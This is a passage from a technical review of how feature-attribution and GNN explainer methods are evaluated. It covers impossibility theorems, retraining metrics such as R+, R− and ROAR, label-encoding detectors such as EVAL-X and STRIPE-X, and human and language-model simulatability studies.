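A reader may want to know something more specific, such as whether raising one feature a little would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies such questions for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference output. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a chosen baseline input. If the class of models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, such methods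 can fail to answer these questions better than random guessing.

A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and compare

$$f(x) = 1 + 2x - 3x^2, \qquad g(x) = 1 - 2x - 3x^2.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 1 at $x = 0$ and average 0, so completeness requires SHAP to give the feature a score of 1 in each case. But at 0, $f$ is increasing and $g$ is decreasing. Any rule that infers the direction from the score must give the same answer for both models, so it will be wrong about one of them. The gradient is 2 for $f$ and −2 for $g$, so its sign gives the direction. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise find that gradients work for questions about very small changes.

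Neither curve is especially steep or jagged, so a limit on steepness would not solve SHAP's problem here. Such a limit would make SHAP informative in this example by the earlier definition, because the score reveals the model's average and the limit ties that average to the model's other outputs. But the reader still would not know whether the model's output was rising or falling. Günther and colleagues accept this kind of gap and call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient.

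The guessing result also covers attempts to identify spurious features and to advise people on how to change a decision. It shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they do. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. In the example, raising $x$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the output of $f$ to 1.17 and that of $g$ to 0.77. This is good advice for a developer, but a person trying to predict the model from its explanations cannot query it.

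Separate scores can fail on very simple models too, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves for functions with a single group of correlated features. A related problem arises when a model outputs 1 if $a$ and $b$ are both present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either feature or both lowers the output by 1, so no two separate scores can add up correctly in every case. A single score for the pair avoids this problem, and *Sum-of-Parts* proves a positive result for grouped scores. For molecules, this favours explanations that treat an amino group and the ring it is attached to as a unit.

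### How far the theorems reach

The negative results are weaker than they sound because the definition of informativeness counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. An anchor with 95% precision can be fully uninformative by this definition, even though a reader who predicts the anchor's answer for randomly drawn matching inputs will be right 95% of the time. The 2023 argument required only that people be able to reproduce decisions approximately, and the anchor lets them do so for inputs that match it. Günther and colleagues leave a version of the framework based on high probability to future work.

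The negative theorems also cover very large classes of models. A reader who knows the form of a network can learn far more from its explanations. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows this for a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units. Each unit is either on or off at a given input, and the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches. The paper's algorithm searches along a line for these jumps, and each one reveals a unit's weights up to their sign. If the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, the algorithm needs roughly $h \log h$ queries to recover a network with identical outputs, regardless of the number of input features. But the algorithm runs on a computer and chooses its own queries, and few people could do the same with a set of heat maps. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit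 explanations, similarly finds that the risk depends on the type of explanation and on what the attacker already knows.

The positive theorems need the same caution because they show only that an explanation carries some information, without measuring how much. For trees of limited depth, the proof for SHAP establishes a restriction only on samples that use up all of a tree's leaves, and a tree with 20 levels can have more than a million leaves.

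The theorems don't cover molecules, because Günther and colleagues deal with tabular data and mostly assume continuous features. When the set of possible inputs is finite, even an ordinary counterfactual counts as informative, because it reveals the model's prediction for an input that could come up, though only for that one.

The theorems support constraining the model, which is a weaker requirement than training an explainer with it. A developer choosing between post-hoc and ante-hoc methods could therefore limit a tree's depth or a network's curvature, disclose the limit, and still use a post-hoc method. The developer could also leave the model unchanged and strengthen the explanation. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a guaranteed limit on how fast it changes within a stated distance. In the slope example, a guarantee that the slope changes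 by at most 1 per unit, up to a distance of 1, again puts $f(1)$ between 2.5 and 3.5.

Such guarantees may be hard to give for ordinary networks. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the slope jumps where a unit switches on. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) traces much of the apparent noise in gradient explanations to the network's architecture, including its use of ReLU. *The Query Channel* (2026) finds that methods that mask parts of the input, such as LIME, may fail to recover a simple and valid explanation even when one exists.

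Training an explainer together with a classifier does not by itself impose any of these limits. If both are flexible enough, one could change their outputs for every other molecule in a finite set without changing the explained molecule's bond scores or prediction. The proof used against gradients would then also apply to an ante-hoc explanation.

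## Retraining a network on explanations alone

Theorems like these show what explanations can fail to reveal about at least one model in a large class. Supporters of ante-hoc explainers also cite an experiment in which researchers train a second network on only the explanations and measure how much of the first network's accuracy it recovers. Kosan and colleagues ran this experiment on seven explainers in their benchmark, GNNX-BENCH. Two of the researchers, Mert Kosan and Ambuj Singh, had also designed RAGE.

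### Sufficiency, R+ and R−

Take a finished GNN, $\Phi$, and a set of $n$ graphs. For each graph $G^i$, an explainer returns a subgraph $G_S^i$. Sufficiency is the share of graphs for which the GNN makes the same prediction from the explanation as from the whole graph:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big(\Phi(G_S^i) = \Phi(G^i)\big)$$

$\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency can be high for uninteresting reasons, because a GNN has to output some class even for an empty graph. If that class is "harmless", an empty explanation passes the test for every molecule that the GNN classifies as harmless.

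The two reproducibility scores require new networks. Researchers train one network, $\Phi_S$, on the explanations alone. They train another, $\Phi_R$, on the residual graphs, which are what remains after the explanation has gone. Both learn from the same labels as the original GNN, and the scores compare accuracy on test data:

$$R^+ = \frac{\mathrm{ACC}(\Phi_S)}{\mathrm{ACC}(\Phi)}, \qquad R^- = \frac{\mathrm{ACC}(\Phi_R)}{\mathrm{ACC}(\Phi)}$$

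Suppose the original GNN has an accuracy of 0.80, the network trained on explanations reaches 0.72, and the network trained on residual graphs reaches 0.76. Then R+ is 0.72/0.80 = 0.90 and R− is 0.76/0.80 = 0.95. If the explanations contain everything the label depends on, R+ should be close to 1 and R− should be much lower.

Guessing can produce a fairly high R+. When the two classes are equally common, a network that ignores its input is right half the time. Compared with the original network's accuracy of 0.80, that gives an R+ of 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. An R+ of 0.90 means that the new network reached an accuracy of 0.72, so it recovered 22 of the 30 percentage points by which the original beat guessing.

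### What the benchmark found

All seven explainers are "factual", meaning that they look for a part of the graph that is enough to produce the prediction. They include GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, which searches connected subgraphs and scores them with Shapley values. For each graph in six datasets, Kosan and colleagues ranked the edges by the explainer's scores and kept the top one, then the top two, and so on up to ten. The datasets include Mutagenicity and IMDB-B, a collection of networks linking actors who appeared in the same films.

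R+ usually rose as the explanations grew, but reaching 1 was hard even with the ten highest-ranked edges. R− stayed close to 1 when those edges were missing, which means a new GNN could usually learn the labels about as well without the explanations as the original had learned them from whole graphs.

The team reported SubgraphX separately and called its results unreliable. SubgraphX needed about 26.5 hours to explain 435 molecules from Mutagenicity, so they ran it only on the test portion of each dataset, which left very few graphs for training and testing new networks. On MUTAG, which has 188 molecules, SubgraphX's R+ is 1.08 with four edges, 0.11 with five and 1.08 with seven. The original GNN's accuracy on MUTAG is 0.925, so an R+ of 1.08 means that the new network classified every test molecule correctly. The averages and spreads in this row are consistent with every run scoring either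 0% or 100%, as happens when the test set is a single molecule.

The fixed range of one to ten edges also affects the other results. Ten edges are about a third of an average molecule in Mutagenicity but only a tenth of an average IMDB-B network, which has 97 edges, so it is not surprising that a GNN can still classify the network with nine tenths of its edges left. The standard explanation for mutagenicity, a nitro group attached to a six-carbon ring, has nine bonds (six in the ring, one joining the ring to the nitrogen, and two to the oxygens). An explanation with eight edges or fewer is too small to contain it.

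Kosan and colleagues draw two different conclusions from the scores. One is that explainers capture particular signals that the GNN learned, but not all the signals in the data. Even a good explanation could miss some signals in the data, since it is meant to explain the GNN. The other conclusion, in an appendix, is that explainers "hardly capture the real cause of the GNN predictions", which would be a serious failure.

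They also suggest that the explanations' incompleteness and instability are "likely a manifestation" of post-hoc training, because an explainer trained after the GNN is finished is trained without information about how the GNN would respond to altered data or a different random seed. They propose training the two jointly and give RAGE as one of three examples. But none of the seven explainers in the benchmark is ante-hoc, so it does not test this suggestion.

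### True labels and duplicate features

Kosan and colleagues introduce R+ as a test of whether a retrained GNN can "still obtain the original predictions". But its formula measures accuracy on the true labels, as does the retraining experiment by Luong and colleagues.

The difference can be large. If the original and the new network are both right on 80% of molecules, R+ is 1.00, but they could agree on anything from 60% of molecules, if they make their mistakes on entirely different ones, to 100%, if they make them on the same ones. In the earlier example, where R+ was 0.90, the two networks could agree on anything from 52% to 92%. Testing whether explanations let a second network reproduce the first would require training it on the first network's predictions and counting the matches.

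R− can also be misleadingly high when an explanation is correct. Suppose every molecule with a nitro group in a dataset also contains chlorine, and no other molecule does. The GNN relies entirely on the nitro group, and the explainer correctly returns it. A new GNN trained on the residual graphs can use the chlorine instead and do just as well, so R− is 1.00.

Using the original GNN without retraining it avoids this. If someone deletes the nitro group and runs the same GNN again, its prediction changes, because this GNN never used the chlorine. GNNX-BENCH includes such a test, called necessity, which measures the share of graphs whose prediction flips when the explanation is removed. Necessity was low, especially on datasets with large graphs, and rose as the explanations grew. This is better evidence than R− that the explanations miss edges the GNN relies on. It isn't conclusive either,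 since a molecule with two nitro groups may keep its prediction after losing one, and the explainers were not built to find edges whose removal flips the prediction.

This applies to both post-hoc and ante-hoc explainers. If nitro groups and chlorine always occur together, an ante-hoc explainer that picks the nitro group will also have an R− of 1.00. A high R− may be a sign of repetitive data, which training the explainer jointly with the network doesn't change.

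### Remove and retrain

Researchers who explain image classifiers encountered these difficulties earlier. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether the pixels that an explanation ranks highest matter. The usual method was to delete those pixels and measure how far the network's accuracy fell. But images with deleted pixels look unlike anything in the network's training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

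They measured the size of this effect on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their network classified 76.7% of intact test images correctly, but only 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced at random. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.5%, so the damaged images still contained most of the information the classifier needed.

Their answer was ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each explanation method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trained five new networks from scratch on the modified images. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly, so ROAR is the counterpart of R−. They also tried keeping the top pixels and replacing the rest, which corresponds to R+.

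Three well-known methods, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better than a random ranking. VarGrad, which scores a pixel by how much its gradient varies over 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better. The results differ when the same rankings decide which pixels to keep. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent.

| Ranking of pixels | Keep only the top 10% | Remove the top 10% | Remove the top 90% |
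|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6 | 72.7 | 63.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.4 | 73.2 | 68.2 |
| VarGrad | 53.4 | 69.2 | 10.4 |

In the first column, higher is better, and Integrated Gradients scores best while VarGrad does worse than chance. In the other two columns, lower is better, and the order is exactly reversed. Hooker and colleagues preferred removal because keeping separated the methods less clearly. But anyone who uses R+ and R− as measures of the same quality has to explain how the same ranking can be best by one and worst by the other.

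They also recognized that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone, so they removed pixels in several steps and looked for a sudden drop. They acknowledged that the network they tested was not the one they had explained.

Part of VarGrad's success may come from the shape of the regions it deletes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting pixels from bird photographs, neither of which used any information from the network. Networks retrained on photographs with half the pixels deleted at scattered points reached 71% accuracy. When the deleted pixels instead formed a single randomly placed rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28%. A rectangle can cover the whole bird, while scattered deletions leave enough of it to recognize.

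Song and colleagues then blurred the explanations themselves, which makes the holes more compact. Blurring uses only the existing scores, so it can't add information about the network, yet one kind of blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. A better ROAR result therefore doesn't show that an explanation contains more information about the network. Something similar could happen with graphs, since only three of the explainers in GNNX-BENCH favour connected subgraphs.

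### Information left behind

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) examines why ROAR ranks respectable methods below chance. It argues that ROAR unrealistically assumes that a good explanation identifies every feature that is useful for the task. A trained network may ignore some useful features. A correct explanation then gives those features low scores, so they remain after the deletion and the new network learns to use them. Cai and colleagues call this residual information.

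One cause is the sign of the scores. Suppose a classifier has learned that stripes are strong evidence for "tiger" and weaker evidence for "cat". The stripes get a high positive score on a picture of a tiger, but may get a negative score on a picture of a striped cat, because they raise the probability of "tiger" more than that of "cat". ROAR deletes the highest scores first, so the stripes disappear from the tigers and stay on the cats. A new network trained on the altered dataset can then identify a striped cat more easily than before. Cai and colleagues prove that deletion makes features more useful in this way under fairly mild conditions.

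Bonds could cause the same problem. GNNExplainer's mask favours the predicted class, so a bond that counts against that class gets a mask value near zero. The bond then stays in the residual graph, where a new GNN can learn from it.

One remedy is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Another is to keep the top features instead of removing them, which tests only whether the explanation has found features that matter, not whether it has found all of them. In one comparison using Integrated Gradients, with 90% of the features removed, retraining on the kept features gave more than 20% higher accuracy than ROAR's procedure. Removing the features with the largest absolute scores gave the lowest accuracy of the three, 6% below random removal. The explanation had therefore separated important pixels from unimportant ones, but ROAR's ordering had hidden this.

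A third change addresses the objection that retraining tests the wrong network. Cai and colleagues adjust only the original network's last layer to the altered images. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also preserves more of the model that the explanation is supposed to describe.

Cai and colleagues' case for the new tests is partly circular. They expect, on theoretical grounds, that Integrated Gradients will beat simpler gradient methods, and they count it in the tests' favour when it does. On a newer type of network, however, the same method was barely distinguishable from random. They suggest that this is because contributions can cancel out, as in the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$. The output stays at zero along the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1), so Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero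 although both affect the output. Theoretical expectations about a method are therefore a weak basis for choosing the test used to evaluate it.

The revised tests favour keeping over removing, and so R+ over R−. But keeping has a weakness of its own.

### When the choice gives away the label

In a hypothetical dataset of chain-shaped molecules, the first bond in every chain joins two carbon atoms, and the last joins a carbon to a hydrogen. A program called a selector takes the whole molecule as input and keeps one bond as the explanation. It keeps the first bond if the label is "yes" and the last if the label is "no".

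A new GNN trained on these explanations scores 100%, because every "yes" comes with a carbon–carbon bond and every "no" with a carbon–hydrogen bond. But every molecule contains both bonds, so the presence of either one doesn't help predict the label. The new GNN can predict it only from which bond the selector chose. A chemist who took the explanation at face value would conclude that carbon–carbon bonds cause mutations.

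The selector doesn't need the true labels. If it follows the predictions of a GNN with an accuracy of 0.80, the new network can reproduce every one of those predictions, and R+ is 1.00.

This fault is known as label encoding. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had noted a milder form of it in ROAR, where a retrained network gains extra cues from the positions of the missing pixels. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed how severe it can become when a selector and a predictor are trained together. The selector chooses some features, the predictor receives only those, and training adjusts both to make the prediction more accurate while penalizing long explanations.

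They prove that this arrangement has a perverse optimum. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the selector can assign one feature to each class and reveal the class by showing that feature. The optimum then uses at most one feature per input. Small images of digits easily have enough features, with 784 pixels for ten classes.

An existing method called L2X did this with handwritten digits. Its predictor identified the digit 96.0% of the time from one pixel per image, often a black one in the background. A network that saw the whole image was right 97.8% of the time. A network retrained on L2X's pixels would probably match L2X's predictor, which would give an R+ of about 0.98 even though the pixels tell a person nothing about the digit's shape.

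Encoding can also be subtler. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines which other evidence is useful. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan predicts the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A jointly trained selector can give the predictor whichever image is useful without ever including the troponin value, because the predictor can infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal. In three artificial datasets built this way, L2X included the deciding feature for between 24% and 62% of inputs, although it mattered for all of them.

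The same could happen with molecules. Suppose an explainer highlighted an amino group only where its neighbours make it dangerous. A GNN retrained on those explanations could learn the easy rule that an amino group means danger. A chemist looking at a new molecule would see the amino group but still not know whether the explainer would highlight it.

### Trying to catch it

The natural remedy is an evaluator that has no chance to learn the code. Jethani and colleagues' version, EVAL-X, is a network that they train on inputs with features hidden at random:

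$$\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, r);\, \eta)\big]$$

Here $r$ is a random pattern that hides each feature with probability one half, $m(x,r)$ is the input with those features hidden, and $q$ is the probability that the evaluator, with weights $\eta$, assigns to the correct label $y$. Because the pattern is independent of the label, the evaluator can learn only from the values left visible. After training, it receives the explanations. If its accuracy is much lower than the original predictor's, the explanations probably encode the label. These are the results for handwritten digits.

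| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

INVASE also trains the selector and predictor together. L2X's 11.4% is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' own method. Its predictor, like EVAL-X, learns from inputs with parts hidden at random, so the selector has to choose features that are informative in themselves. Two radiologists compared four methods on 50 chest X-rays and ranked REAL-X 1.08 on average, against 2.29 for the runner-up.

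EVAL-X detects crude encoding but not more sophisticated encoding. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tried to fool it with film reviews. Their program used nothing from the classifier except its verdict on a review, positive or negative, and returned the words in the review that were most typical of that verdict in the training data. EVAL-X was right only 61.5% of the time with one word per review, but 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with 100, almost the same as the classifier's 92.5%.

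Hsia and colleagues also gamed a version of the sufficiency test. They wrapped a classifier in a program that detected when the input was an explanation and then output the expected answer with full confidence, while leaving predictions on normal reviews unchanged. With this wrapper, even randomly chosen words could get better scores than the ordinary explanations had. The manipulation was deliberate, but it shows that high scores on such tests are possible without any improvement in the explanations.

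Whether typical words count as encoding depends on the definition. A word such as "terrible" is real evidence of a bad review, even if a program chose it for the wrong reason. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply a precise criterion. Let $v$ be a set of features, $x_v$ their values, and $E_v$ a variable that is 1 if the explainer selected exactly that set and 0 otherwise. An explanation is encoding if, with some positive probability, it falls among cases where

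$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v$$

This means that the label and the selection are still statistically related given the values of the selected features. When the two are unrelated given those values, Puli and colleagues say that "what you see is what you get".

Their main example has three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each a fair coin flip. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 when $c$ is 1, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 when $c$ is 0. The explainer shows $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second, and never shows $c$. If a reader sees "$a = 1$" and goes by that value alone, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, because $a$ predicts the label half the time and is unrelated to it the other half. A reader who knows how the explainer chooses can also infer from its choice of $a$ that $c$ is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

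ROAR gives this explanation a perfect score because, once the displayed feature is removed, the other two carry no information about the label, and a retrained network can only guess. EVAL-X does little better here. Its best guess is always that the label equals the displayed value, which is right 90% of the time. No predictor can beat that even with all three features, so there is no drop in accuracy to reveal a problem.

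Puli and colleagues prove that the highest possible EVAL-X score always belongs to an explanation that does not encode. Their theorem puts no limit on the explanation's length. When explanations are kept short, as they usually are, an encoding one can score higher, so the theorem doesn't contradict the experiment with film reviews. In the example, if only one feature may appear, showing $a$ or $b$ as described scores higher than always showing $c$.

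Puli and colleagues therefore propose STRIPE-X, which uses the mutual information between the label and the selection, given the displayed values. This quantity is zero exactly when there is no encoding. STRIPE-X provably ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. They used it to find encoding in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews. The ranking is perhaps too strict for some purposes, since it places "always show $c$" above the explanation that shows $a$ or $b$, although $c$ alone is useless for predicting the label.

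### Why joint training is exposed

An ante-hoc explainer for molecules has the features that Jethani and colleagues warn about. The explainer sees the whole molecule, the classifier sees only what the explainer passes on, and both are trained on the same errors. The classifier can therefore respond to the explainer's choice of bonds instead of the chemistry of those bonds. Encoding a yes-or-no label takes only two different selections, and even a small molecule allows far more. If the explainer passes on scores between 0 and 1, as RAGE does, the scores themselves can encode the label.

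With GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, the GNN was trained on whole molecules and its weights were fixed before the explainer started, so the two can't be trained to share a code. R+ can still be misleading for post-hoc methods, because the retrained network can learn a code by itself. GNNExplainer picks bonds that support whichever class the GNN predicted, so its selection may help the retrained network infer that prediction even where the bonds themselves are weak evidence.

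R+ is also biased towards ante-hoc models. An ante-hoc model's classifier has already learned to predict labels from explanations. Training a new network on the same explanations largely repeats that step, so the new network's accuracy should be close to the original's and R+ should be close to 1, whether or not a chemist could make sense of the explanations. A GNN explained post hoc learned from entire molecules, and the retrained network has to match its accuracy with a fraction of the bonds. Cutting the explanations down to their highest-scoring bonds reduces this bias, because it removes some of the ante-hoc classifier's input too.

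The retraining experiment by Luong and colleagues, in which ante-hoc explainers came out ahead on Mutagenicity, can therefore be read in at least two ways. The ante-hoc explainers may have found more informative bonds, or their selections may be easier for another network to decode. The second reading, encoding, is only a possibility here, and REAL-X shows that a model can learn its own selections and largely avoid it. One could separate the two readings by training an evaluator on randomly chosen subgraphs, as in EVAL-X, and giving it the explanations from both kinds of method. If the advantage of the ante-hoc explainers disappeared, encoding would be the more likely cause.

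## Whether people can predict a model from its explanations

The 2023 argument was about people, but Luong et al. and Kosan et al. both trained new networks instead of asking people to predict a GNN's output. Other researchers have tested people on text, tables and photographs, mostly with post-hoc explanations.

### How to test a person

Tests of simulatability take two forms. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. For example, a chemist might see a new compound and predict whether the GNN will classify it as mutagenic. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output after a stated change to the input. The chemist might see how the GNN classified a compound, then predict its classification after a chlorine atom replaces the nitro group.

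A high score on either test shows little about the explanations unless it is compared with the score of people who haven't seen them. If a network judges the sentiment of 81% of film reviews correctly, someone who ignores the network and judges every review correctly will match 81% of its predictions. To guard against this, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how well people predicted the model before seeing any explanations. They also chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant that always giving the true answer would score only 50%.

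In the forward test, people also saw no explanations for the inputs on which they had to predict the model's output, because an explanation can give the answer away. LIME's display, for instance, includes the model's predicted probability. A person who reads the answer off the display learns no more about the model than a retrained network does when it exploits label encoding.

### Five methods for text and tables

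Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. Their study used one network that classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the network's outputs for altered inputs, first without an explanation of its prediction for the original input and then with one.

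Three of the five methods were post-hoc: LIME, anchors, and a "decision boundary" method that shows a series of edits leading to a different prediction. The prototype method was ante-hoc. It uses a neural network that predicts the class of whichever prototype learned in training is closest to the input, and shows that prototype as the explanation. A composite method combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns divide the responses by type of data, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test.

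| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

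Only two of the 20 changes are clearly above zero, those for LIME on tabular data and for the prototype model in counterfactual tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one comparison in 20 would pass by chance even if no explanation helped. For several other methods, the intervals include gains of ten points or more, so the experiment can't rule out that those methods help.

LIME may have done better on tables because every record has the same columns, so what a student learns about age or education from one record applies to the next. But the five words LIME picks out of one film review may never appear in another.

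In one test item, the network had classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor for this prediction was the word "bittersweet". The students had to predict the output for an altered version that began "A teary film". The anchor covers only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

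The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for a prediction. They rated LIME and the composite method highest, although the composite did not clearly improve their predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there is no good evidence that people can tell which explanations will help them. This matters for any explainer, post-hoc or ante-hoc, whose designers rely on users' approval as evidence that it works.

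### Heat maps of photographs

In 2022, Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online for a larger experiment, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They objected that Hase and Bansal's students had always predicted the same inputs first without explanations and then with them, so practice alone could have raised the second score. In their own experiment, each person saw only one kind of explanation, or none.

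About 240 people remained in each of the three tasks after screening. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves but had learned to rely on the background (snow or grass). In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot separate by shape. The third used a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants studied five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images shown without explanations. They did this three times and could look back at the earlier examples while answering.

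Six groups each saw heat maps from a different post-hoc method during the study phase. Another group saw maps computed from the image without using the network, in case any highlighting made people pay closer attention. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations, so 1.00 means no benefit.

| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
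| Computed without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad produced statistically significant gains on huskies and wolves. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM's maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the network's outputs, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients produced statistically significant gains on the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

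The result for huskies and wolves is hard to reconcile with the claim that post-hoc explanations do not let people reproduce a model's decisions. The network's weights were fixed and the participants never saw them, yet many people learned a rule from the heat maps that worked on new photographs. However, the rule was unusually simple, because people only had to look at the background.

Colin and colleagues suggest why heat maps helped so little with the foxes. A heat map shows which part of an image the network relied on, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know whether the network responds to their length, width or shape. Rudin's husky example shows the same limitation, because the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look the same. To test their explanation, Colin and colleagues measured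 how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The heat maps helped less when the regions looked more alike, and the fox regions scored high on similarity with every method.

Scores on the standard measure of faithfulness, which is based on deleting the highest-ranked pixels, did not indicate which methods would help people predict the model. Some methods that scored best were among the least useful to people. So even if an ante-hoc explainer beats post-hoc ones on such a measure, its users may be no better at predicting the model.

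### Explanations in words, and language models as judges

Language models can explain their own answers in ordinary sentences, which might seem easier to use than a heat map. They can also replace human participants, which makes experiments much cheaper. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested both people and language models as predictors.

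GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, answered yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained its answers. Some explanations were reasoning it wrote out before answering, called chains of thought, and the others were justifications it wrote afterwards. Twenty-eight volunteers then predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of the questions, first without the explanations and then with them.

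The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, but made them much more confident, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations led people to replace correct predictions with wrong ones. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this as a sign of what GPT-4 would conclude about police officers.

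The language models that acted as judges gained far more. Averaged over explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and about 15 for the stronger one. The judges could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. On questions that both a person and the judge answered, their predictions matched only about 60% of the time, and random guesses on yes-or-no questions would match half the time. A large gain for a language model is therefore weak evidence that people would gain too.

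Chains of thought and later justifications were about equally useful to the judges, but not in a second study by the same researchers, published in June. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested three small open models on questions about Wikipedia passages. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, was given a small model's answer to one question and predicted the small model's answer to another question about the same passage. The study used 1,204 such pairs and no human participants.

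The gains depended heavily on the form of the explanation. A chain of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18.4 to 24.0 percentage points, depending on the model being explained. A justification written after the answer added only 2.8 to 4.5 points. Hong and Roth also used a post-hoc attribution method that alters the passage and records how the answer changes. Naming the most influential sentence added 9.9 to 16.9 points, while naming the most influential word added almost nothing. When another language model rewrote the attribution results as a more fluent sentence, the gain was only about two points.

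Much of what the chains of thought conveyed was not specific to the model that produced them, so the results support explanations that come before the prediction less than they may appear to. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini the reasoning of one model, Llama-3-8B, and asked it to predict the other two. The gain averaged 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 when it predicted Llama itself. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information that worked equally well for other models. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that no Office of Eastern Medicine appears in the passage, so any competent reader would give the same answer to the follow-up question of when that office was founded.

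*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language models can predict a classifier's outputs well without explanations. The language models received a description of the classification task and the names of the classes, but no explanations or examples of the classifier's predictions. On several datasets they still predicted more than 70% of its outputs, although the classifier was wrong on half the test items.

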